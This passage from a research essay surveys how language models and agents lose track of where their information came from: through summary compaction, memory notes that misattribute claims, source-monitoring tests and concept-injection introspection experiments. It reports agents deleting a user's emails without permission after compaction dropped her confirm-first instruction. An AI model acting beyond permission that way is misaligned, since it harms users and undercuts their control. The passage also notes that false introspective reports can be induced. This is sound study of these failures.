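The originals behind a model's weights are books, web pages and other documents. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program adjusts the same weights for an enormous number of passages, much as a Hopfield network stores all its patterns in the same connections. So the model keeps no record of the occasion on which it learned a particular fact. What it learned from one passage can blend with what it learned from similar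 ones, and later training can weaken it. The only marks of origin are those that were in the text, such as an author's name that usually appears beside a quotation.

The context window, by contrast, holds the text itself. Software labels each part with its source, usually as system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool (the output of a program such as a search engine). Text doesn't fade while it stays in the window, but when a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop some of the text or replace it with shorter text.

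Many systems also keep external notes, which are files or databases that software saves between conversations and copies back into the window when they seem relevant. Some systems save the original conversations and documents word for word, while others have a model rewrite them as short statements such as "The user lives in Seattle", which can lose detail or go out of date. A database can also store each note's author and date. Martin and Deutscher might compare such notes to the formulae that the student burned into his palm, and deny that the model remembers the conversation. But a system that relies on notes still needs a way to identify where their content came from.

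### What a summary leaves out

*Compaction* means replacing a long session with a shorter text. It matters most for agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or an email program. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the usual method is to have a model write a summary, as the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI do. A simpler method deletes certain kinds of text, such as old tool results. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the model then receives only the shorter text, so it no longer has whatever was left out.

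This is the closest thing in a language model to a faded trace. The summary came from the session and holds less than the session did, and the model has to continue without the original. *KVMem* (2026) states the resulting problem in one line. If *C* is the process that compacts a history, there can be two histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ such that

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

For example, one user might ask an agent to delete her promotional emails, and another might ask it only to suggest which ones to delete. If both sessions are summarized as "Task: clean up promotional emails", a model that reads only the summary cannot tell which request the user made.

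Some losses of this kind are unavoidable. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must record coin tosses in a summary of fixed size. A summary of 1,000 bits can distinguish every possible sequence of 1,000 tosses, but there are twice as many sequences of 1,001 tosses, so some of them must share a summary. Summarising an earlier summary loses still more. However, the paper also points out that software can save the full history outside the window and let the agent look up the toss it needs. Premise 4 of the original argument, that the original cannot come back for comparison, is therefore true of people, but whether it is true of a machine depends on how the machine is designed.

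*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and unusual cases first, while generalisations survive. A summary might keep the fact that a cancer drug works against several related enzymes but omit the measurements of how well it works against each. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that a summary can introduce new errors when the agent has little chance to catch them.

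Instructions about *how* to do a task are especially easy to lose. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that she had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and that it had then rapidly deleted emails from her inbox. Wang, Zhang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a summary replaced it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything.

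In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left it out. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was a large part of the problem, but the agent sometimes disobeyed it even when it could still read it.

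Hobbes thought the visitor to a foreign city would notice that streets were missing from his image of it. The agent had no such sign that anything was missing, because a summary without the instruction still reads as a complete description of the task. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the agent was carrying out a request the user had never made.

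Wang and colleagues then tested 15 such instructions in three kinds of long session, and found that the summaries and other shortened texts kept 17% of them on average. But GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and under 7% in another, and some models kept about 90% when the session was only a tenth as long. The researchers had made many of the sessions by joining separate conversations, which probably made the instructions easier to overlook. But even in real coding sessions, no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that users had written into their requests.

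The remedy was to have a small model read each of the user's messages and copy any standing instructions into a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

### Notes that lose their source

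A note can record a claim accurately without recording who made it. Suppose a user says in one conversation that she lives in Seattle. In another, a document lists Seattle as her home, but she never confirms it. The system may save the same note both times, "The user lives in Seattle", although only the first conversation gives it good reason to update her address.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other it came from another source, such as a third party, a tool or the assistant. They combined seven ways of writing notes with seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source justified. The remaining combination avoided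 this error only because it kept no claims from sources other than the user.

On average, the systems kept 61.5% of the user's own claims and 26% of other claims. They stored 17.8% of the other claims, about two-thirds of the ones they kept, in a form that overstated their authority. In one kind of case the researchers included, the assistant makes a suggestion that the user never accepts, and the note records it as the user's decision. This error of commission is much like that of people who imagine an action and later think they performed it, since the system treats its own idea as having come from outside.

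We can use these averages to estimate how likely a plain note is to have come from the user. Suppose that half of the claims in a set of conversations come from the user, and that the system stores the user's claims just as plainly as the ones it promotes. Then about 78% of the plain notes will have come from the user. If only one claim in ten comes from the user, the figure drops to about 28%, although the notes look the same. So a plain note is some evidence of where a claim came from, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else the system reads.

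Shortening a text doesn't have to remove the source of its claims. When Zhan and colleagues told the models which passage to keep, the notes retained 83.5% of the claims that did not come from the user, but overstated the authority of 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed, the notes retained almost as many claims and overstated the authority of only 9.9%. The models could evidently record the source but often didn't unless asked.

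Notes can also leave out the doubt someone expressed when first making a claim. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied an agent that grants or refuses requests for access to a computer system. An early remark in each conversation implied that Alice was an administrator, but she later lost those rights. If the same conversation mentioned the loss, two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, updated their notes, and the agent refused all 16 requests that it should have refused or checked. If the change happened outside the conversation, both products stored the old remark as a plain fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

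Kwon also gave five models different versions of the same false note. When the note stated flatly that Alice's clearance was "admin", each model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" lowered that rate to 47% in one model but barely changed it in the other four. Saying that Alice was "probably" an admin lowered it to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model, but most of the models treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion.

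These were small, constructed tests by one independent researcher, so the exact percentages matter little. But they suggest that confident wording can influence a model the way Hume thought liveliness influences people. A memory product can make a doubtful remark sound certain by rewriting it once, much as Hume's liar makes an invented story lively by repeating it.

### Labels of origin

The obvious solution is to label each piece of content when it arrives. Speaker tags record which participant produced a message, and timestamps record when it arrived. A digital signature gives stronger protection. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone changes even one word of the message, the check fails.

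People have nothing like this for their memories. If the painter's image of the farm had come with the date of his childhood visit, he would have known at once that he had not made it up. But a label shows only where a record came from. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system that saves the original conversation before extracting facts from it, states this limit explicitly. If a user says something false or sarcastic, the system can show that she said it, but not that it is true. Likewise, a signature proves that someone with the key signed the message, but that person may have been lying, mistaken or writing fiction.

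A system also has to keep its labels when the content changes. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several memory products and reports that mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact, and that Memobase deletes its sources, while Supermemory keeps the passage each memory came from. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so it calls for some caution.

Who can write the label matters as much as what it records. Software outside the model normally adds the speaker tags in a conversation. But if the model summarises the conversation and writes that "the user approved the plan", that attribution is its own and may be wrong. A later model needs a reason to trust the summary, and a second note by the same model doesn't provide one, just as Russell's man could not check one memory image against another without already trusting the second. The checking can end at a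 record that the model cannot alter, such as a log of the original messages.

Zhan and colleagues tested a system of this kind. A model chose the message that best supported each note, and software then labelled the note according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. In an end-to-end test, the share of cases with unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The label still depends on the model choosing the right message, but the model cannot set the label directly.

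A person with access to the original conversation can also check the notes against it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) does this for the memories ChatGPT stores about its users, grading each one on a five-point scale from directly stated by the user to unsupported or contradicted. This is a third-person marker in the Stanford Encyclopedia's sense because it compares the note with its source, which a model with only the note cannot do.

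### Supplied words and invented words

If labels can get lost, a model would benefit from being able to recognise its own contributions without them. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models can do this, using a task psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people. They tested six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. The task's word pairs came from the same kind of lists Roediger and McDermott used to produce false memories.

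For some pairs, the researchers gave the model both words and asked it to copy the second. For others, they gave only the first word and asked the model to generate the second. The model then had to label the second word "external" if the researchers had supplied it or "internal" if the model had generated it. It also rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, this question followed immediately, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models identified 100% of their own words. Their scores on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94% right when it answered everything in one reply and 100% when it answered in separate turns, but the smallest Gemma model got only 48% in separate turns.

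Many of the errors on supplied words began with a copying error. In the version with a single reply, the smallest Gemma model wrote a different word from the supplied one 63% of the time. If it then called that word "internal", its answer was marked wrong, even though it had produced the word itself. The model also made errors on words it had copied correctly. In the version with separate turns, it called nearly half of these words its own. Its perfect score on its own words was therefore partly due to a general tendency to answer "internal".

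The second experiment added a delay. The model completed 10 or 20 pairs before the test began. On each trial, it saw the first word of an earlier pair and had to say where the second word had come from. In half of the sessions, it received feedback on its answers. The model made 72,000 judgements across 4,800 sessions.

| | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
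| Without feedback | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| All sessions | 66% | 48% | 57% |

Overall, the models did only slightly better than the 50% average expected from guessing. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that supplied words were easier because they carry richer perceptual and contextual features, as source monitoring theory says perceived events do. But the table supports a simpler explanation for much of the difference, which is that the models were mostly inclined to answer "external" whatever the source. Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. The clearest case was one of the larger Gemma models, which called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 sessions.

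Signal detection theory separates this kind of bias from a real ability to tell the sources apart. It measures that ability with *d′*, the distance between the averages for the two kinds of item, in standard deviations. Without feedback, *d′* was close to zero for most of the models, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.0 in the shorter sessions and 1.6 in the longer ones. The 2.0 is a good result, because each shorter session tested only five words of each kind, and with the researchers' correction for small samples, the highest possible score was about 2.8.

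In the shorter sessions, feedback raised Llama 3.3's *d′* slightly, to 2.3, but the model became *more* confident, on the whole, when it was wrong than when it was right. With feedback, the smallest Gemma model's *d′* fell to about −1, which means it tended to swap the two answers. A model that swaps them consistently must still have some information about the source. The test instructions were rather convoluted, so the model may have misunderstood what the two answers meant.

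In the delayed test, confidence ratings were almost no use for deciding which answers to trust. Within a session, the average confidence of right and wrong answers differed by about a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale. Confidence depended much more on which model gave the answer than on whether the answer was right.

These failures are surprising because the models apparently still had the evidence in their input. According to the study's Methods, each session was a single continuous conversation, so the earlier turns were still present during the test. A model only had to find the first word again and check whether the researchers had left a blank beside it. Llama 3.3's success suggests that at least that model could read the transcript.

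The researchers left the context window at the default length set by Ollama, the program they used to run the models, so its length is uncertain. Ollama's *Context length* gives defaults of roughly 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory, whereas its *FAQ* gives 4,096. If the window was only about 4,000 tokens, the longer sessions with feedback may have lost their earliest turns. But the shorter sessions without feedback used brief messages that would probably have fitted, and most of the models were close to chance there too. So most models probably used the record badly even when it was intact.

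Ranjan and colleagues did not test any frontier models, which may do much better. Looking up a word in a short transcript is fairly easy for a capable model, and the gap between Llama 3.3 and the others shows how much the choice of model matters. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a model can do once the transcript is gone, because the transcript was probably still there.

### Names a model knows

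A model has no transcript of its training to consult, but it may still have something like a feeling of familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) using *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a network's activations into a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, as one it could recall facts about.

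To find out whether the model used these signals, the researchers changed them. They could make the model refuse to answer questions about people and things it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused, which showed that the signals influenced its answers. The researchers also found that the signals disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model produces its answer.

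The sparse autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, the version that exists before developers turn it into a chat assistant, yet changing those features also affected whether the assistant refused to answer. The researchers concluded that the later training had probably repurposed an existing mechanism. The assistant may therefore have learned to say "I don't know" partly by connecting that response to features the base model already had.

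In 2025 Anthropic described how such a mechanism can go wrong in one of its Claude models. The model declined to answer by default, and a familiar name switched this default off. That works well when the model knows both the name and the fact. But if it has often seen a historian's name in bibliographies and has never read where she was born, the familiar name still switches the default off, and the model names a plausible town instead of saying it doesn't know.

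This is an error of commission, and it resembles the mistakes people make when something feels familiar for the wrong reason. The signal is accurate, because the name did appear in the model's training data, but the model mistakenly treats familiarity with the name as evidence about the birthplace. Raising the criterion for answering would prevent some of these inventions but cause needless refusals. A signal for the particular fact would be a better remedy.

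Even a signal that the model had learned the fact would not identify the source. A model that correctly gives the historian's birthplace might have learned it from an encyclopedia, an obituary or a novel in which she appears. Known-name signals only help to separate what the model learned from what it makes up. It is a separate question whether a model can report such a signal or is merely influenced by it.

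### Asking a model what was in its training data

If a user asks a model whether it trained on a certain book, a correct answer would not show that the model had recognised anything in its weights. It may have inferred the answer from reports that developers commonly use such books, or from the assumption that any famous novel was probably included. An outsider could make the same inference. Similarly, a person might infer that he learned about Conakry at school without remembering any lesson.

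A developer who knows exactly what the training data contained could run a better test. She could train a model on only one article from each pair of similar articles, then ask it which one it had trained on. She would also ask a second model, trained on neither article, to pick the one the first had trained on. If both models chose correctly 60% of the time, the articles must contain clues, such as the fame of their subjects. If the first model reached 80% while the second stayed at 60%, the first would have information that the second lacked, which is what privileged access requires.

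Familiarity would be a weak guide even then. A model can assign a high probability to a sentence because it trained on that sentence or on thousands like it, just as *sleep* fit the theme of Roediger and McDermott's lists without being on them. Long and unusual passages give better evidence because they are less likely to be reproduced by chance. Someone is unlikely to write a page identical to one in an obscure diary without having seen it, whereas many people could independently write the same ten-word sentence about the weather.

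As with free recall in people, a model's own output is harder for it to judge, because the weights that produced a passage are likely to assign it a high probability afterwards. If the model reproduces a page of the diary and presents it as new, it makes the same mistake as Martin and Deutscher's painter. Like the painter's parents, a developer who can search the training data can show where the page came from.

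## Whether a language model's reports draw on its internal states

Some language models have internal signals for familiar names, and these signals influence whether the model answers a question. But a state can influence what a system does even if the system can't report it, just as people's pupils widen in the dark without their noticing. Models are also trained on huge numbers of human descriptions of remembering, doubting and deciding, so they can convincingly describe an inner state whether or not they are in it.

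In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account listed six steps. The last included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

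### What makes a report grounded

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report that draws on a model's internal states. One, *accuracy*, is that the report is true. Another, *grounding*, is that the report depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that says it is a language model is right, but it may say so only because it was trained to.

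The *internality* condition requires the state to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that has mentioned bread in every sentence could infer from its own reply that it is preoccupied with bread, but any other reader could infer the same thing from that text.

Lindsey's last condition, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. It requires the model to register that it has a thought before or while it reports the thought. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate the parts of the network that make it say "love", and it replies, "I am thinking about love." The reply is accurate, and the stimulated state caused it. But the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because that is the usual way to answer the question, and then produced the word that the stimulation made more likely,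 without first registering a thought about love. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

Comșa and Shanahan require less. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two, even if that process runs through the model's own output. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They set it low and asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate it. The model wrote that its recent replies had been consistent and not very creative, and on that basis correctly estimated that the setting was low. When they set it high, the model wrote, in rather garbled prose, that it had no such setting.

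Anyone who read the same replies could have made the correct estimate. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore propose a stricter definition that requires privileged access. A model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge. Lindsey finds this definition more convincing than the lighter one.

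The lighter definition is defensible, since people also learn about themselves by observing what they do. But the stricter definition is closer to what Martin and Deutscher's painter needed. His parents could already judge his picture from the outside, and he had no better information than they did.

### Adding a concept to the activations

To check whether a report about an internal state is true, a researcher has to know what the state is. Lindsey solved this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents the concept of bread:

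*v* = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(other words)

A network does its calculations in a series of stages called layers. At one of these, he added *v* to the activations the model would otherwise have had:

*h*′ = *h* + *kv*

Here *h* is the model's ordinary activations, and *k* is the strength of the addition.

The model first read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before naming it. The order matters because injecting the concept of bread also makes a model more likely to write "bread", and the model could then infer from the word that something was wrong.

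Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when a concept was added at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials where Lindsey added nothing. In one odd failure, with the concept of the ocean added, it denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. In another, it began to deny that anything was unusual, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

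Lindsey tested whether the added concepts simply made the model more likely to say yes. He added them while the model answered unrelated questions to which it would normally say no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about bread. When he told it that it could name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

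If half the trials contain an added concept, and the model reports 20% of these concepts and never gives a false alarm, then a "yes" is always right, but after a "no" there is still a 44% chance that the researcher added a concept. Outside the experiment, even a "yes" could be poor evidence, because 100 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the rate were 3% and only one conversation in a thousand contained an added concept, fewer than 1% of the "yes" answers would be right.

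Lindsey also checked whether an added concept gets mixed up with what the model reads. He added an unrelated concept while the model processed a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did much better than chance at both tasks. The text and the added concept therefore remained separate enough for a model to retrieve either one when asked. This test requires less than reality monitoring does, because Lindsey told the model whether to look for text or for a thought.

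### Putting words in the model's mouth

Users of some models can write the beginning of the model's reply. Lindsey used this to test whether a model can tell what it meant to say from what someone else made it say. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

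He then repeated the trial, but added the concept of bread to the activations while the model was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared. The model accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the concept of a different word, or adding the concept of bread after the inserted word, did not have this effect.

A model could judge whether it meant to say a word by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by checking its earlier activations, which already contain a prediction of what comes next. Lindsey favours the second explanation because the model's answer changed when he altered the activations and left the text the same. This evidence is good but not conclusive. The added concept could have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a more natural response. Lindsey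 confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence, but it could do that even if it interpreted the sentence as related to bread.

If his explanation is right, the model is comparing an output with a trace. A language model's software keeps results of its earlier calculations while the text is in the context window, so the model can compare a word with what it was about to produce. The word seems intended if it fits the earlier activations and accidental if it does not. This resembles the matching in MINERVA 2. Hume, by contrast, thought nobody could call back a past impression and compare it with a present idea.

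Altering the trace therefore changes the model's answer. Nothing in the stored activations shows that the researcher added the concept of bread, so the comparison can work correctly and still give the wrong answer. If we treat the answer as a memory of an intention, it is an error of commission, like Dokic's memory of flying on Concorde, which came from what his parents told him. Repeating the comparison would not correct the error, because the trace would still be altered. The model would need separate evidence of how the trace came about.

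### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lindsey's first test counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed an added concept and named it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured noticing and naming separately in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Neither model gave any false alarms in several dozen trials with nothing added. With a concept added, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's figures were 32% and 13%.

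The models often gave the same wrong answer. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of the time it chose "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had added. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "violin" for "trumpet". People with a word on the tip of their tongue usually do better, since many of the fragments they recall belong to it.

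Three further experiments supported the separation. In one, Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the name of the concept early in the conversation, where it would normally have said "Ok". This clue helped the model name the concept much more than it helped the model detect one. At one layer, for example, Qwen named the concept correctly 24% of the time, up from 6%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. The clue alone never caused a false alarm.

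In another experiment, they stopped adding the concept just before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when they had added it at the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

These results suggest that a model notices early on that something is unusual, but names the right concept only if the continuing addition pushes it towards that word. A correct name may then be no better grounded than "I am thinking about love" in Lindsey's example. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection. On their reading of it, people do detect that something unusual has happened in their minds, and then make up an explanation of what it was.

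Even the detection result calls for some caution. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on the layers where it mainly reported its own. But even at one of these layers, with a concept added, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A tendency to agree with strange suggestions probably contributes to the detection result, but it doesn't fully explain it, because Qwen said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts of its own.

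### How a model might notice

The strongest evidence that added concepts do more than make models say yes comes from studying a model's internal calculations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the calculations in Google's Gemma 3 27B that lead from an added concept to a claim of having detected one, and finds a two-stage process.

The model's default answer to the question is "no". Features in its later layers, which the researchers call *gates*, promote this answer. Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of weak *evidence carriers*, each of which becomes more active when the activations move in a particular direction. Some respond to specific subjects, such as geology, and others to more general features of text, such as interjections. When enough of them are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

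The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. They added concepts as before, but reset the most important gates to the values they have when nothing is added, and detection fell from about 40% to 10%. When they instead added no concept but gave the gates the values they would have had with one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25% of the time. So the gates control the report, and someone who can change them can produce a false one.

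Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming. When the researchers forced the model to begin its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 58% of the time with ordinary gates and 46% with reset ones. This is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming mostly rely on different processes.

The ability to detect an added thought seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The base version of Gemma reported a thought about 40% of the time whether or not the researchers had added one. They also tested versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. Training on examples of good answers did not help. Reliable detection appeared only after preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers.

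Training can also make models less likely to report what they detect. Chat assistants often learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that produces refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. This may only mean that the model lowered its criterion for saying yes. If its true false-alarm rate before the change was one in a thousand, *d′* was about 1.8 both before and after. In that case, the model said yes more often but was no better at telling the trials apart. Macar and colleagues also trained a different adjustment specifically for this task. It raised detection sharply without causing any false alarms on new concepts, which is harder to explain by a lower criterion.

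Lindsey points out that models never encounter added concepts in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose. A general ability to detect when something does not fit its context would help a model predict text, and the two-stage process in Gemma could well be an ability of this kind. The process shows that the model's reports depend on its internal states in a fairly complicated way, but not that the model represents those states as its own.

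### A concept that is no longer there

In most of these experiments, the researchers were still adding the concept while the model answered, so the task was more like perceiving than remembering. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues came closer to testing memory in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They added a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange in a conversation, and stopped before asking about it. They had fixed the words of this exchange in advance, so the transcript contained no clue. The model could detect the concept only from the results of calculations stored during that exchange.

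When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues simply asked the model whether a concept had been injected, it almost always answered "no". The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injected concept and 0.3% with one. They then gave the model a document that explained how it might access its earlier states. The probability of a "yes" rose to 40% when they had injected a concept, but to only 0.8% when they had not.

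This result depends heavily on the wording. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75% without the document to 38% with it, below the 50% expected from guessing. In Qwen, the added concept also affected some answers unrelated to introspection. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points.

The researchers also examined what the model would have answered if its calculations had stopped at an earlier layer. Signs of the added concept appeared about three-quarters of the way through the network, grew stronger, and then weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore deny that anything happened even when its activations contain good evidence of the added concept.

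A late layer also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had added. With the best prompt, it contained 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits, which is about as useful as narrowing the nine concepts down to three. The layer's predictions varied widely in accuracy, from almost always right for programming to never right for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that this need not mean the model recognised anything, because adding the concept earlier may simply have made its name more likely.

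A model can report some states more easily than others. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Gemma, detection ranged from 97% for trees to 0% for monuments. Macar and colleagues found that the concepts Gemma detected most often tended to differ from the others along one direction in the activations, and that a concept's position along this direction correlated with how strongly its numbers favoured its own name. A model may therefore notice states more easily if it can easily put them into words, though other directions mattered about as much. These results give no reason to think that a model can report everything in its activations.

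### Information that was in the input all along

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They accept that a test of introspection must require privileged access, and add that the model must also use second-order representations, meaning representations of its other representations. They first criticize two studies that, in their view, do not even establish privileged access.

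In one study, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a baby that one loves her or hates her. They sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations. The model then saw some of the sentences with their group labels and had to predict the labels of others. It did fairly well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activations.

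But the labels could also reflect what the sentences were about. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the numbers that represented the input words before the network processed them. When the labels came from the main pattern of variation in the activations, these classifiers did as well as the model or better. For the version of the task where the labels came from a direction trained to separate right from wrong conduct, the researchers trained the direction on random moral labels instead. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

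They obtained a similar result for a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The study tested whether models could report how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. In one comparison, Llama 3 70B predicted the right label out of three 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. An outsider with the same input could therefore do at least as well as the model.

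Models may still sometimes have privileged access to what they have learned. Singh and colleagues themselves describe a more carefully controlled study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave randomly assigned weights to five features of something, such as a flat or a holiday. The training examples showed the people's choices but not the weights. In a new conversation, the model then reported how much each feature mattered, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used. Models without this training could not guess the weights.

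The model could therefore report something it had learned in training that nobody could infer from the question. But it may have stored a fact about its preferences, much as a person knows that he prefers tea without examining his mind each time. The reports also do not show that it could recall any of the choices that had taught it those preferences.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more favourable. Using a set of tests called Introspect-Bench, it reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, roughly their tendencies to respond in certain ways, and that they acquire it without specific training. This is some evidence against the claim that models have no privileged access at all. But knowing how one would respond, which Lindsey prefers to call self-modelling, differs from knowing what state one is in now.

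### Unusual prompts and altered activations

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an added concept requires privileged access, since the input contains no sign of it. But they object that Lindsey compared altered trials only with ordinary ones. In both kinds of trial, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are either both true or both false, so a model that can detect only that something is unusual would score the same as one that can detect the alteration itself.

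They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and put an obsessive passage at the start of the prompt. For instance, they wrote that the model could not stop thinking about sushi and that everything was about sushi. A model that detects when a researcher has changed its activations should not report an injected thought in these trials.

Researchers tested five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injected thought under any condition. The other four often reported one when they had only read a strange prompt. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 49% of these trials, but on only 11% of the trials in which the researchers had injected a concept.

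They then let the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Answered "neither" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Added a concept to the activations | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added an obsessive passage to the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

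Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model attributed an added concept to the prompt almost as often as it reported an injected thought. The table shows a slight sign of success. When the model reported interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time if the researchers had added a concept and 38% of the time if they had changed the prompt. But the rates varied greatly between concepts, and with the other wording the model did no better than chance.

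The model usually missed the obsessive passage, which is odd because it could have just read it. It may have failed partly because it misunderstood what the researchers meant by a manipulated prompt. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about as well when they told it, falsely, that they had changed its weights as when they told it, correctly, that they had changed its activations. It could apparently tell that something had changed, but not what.

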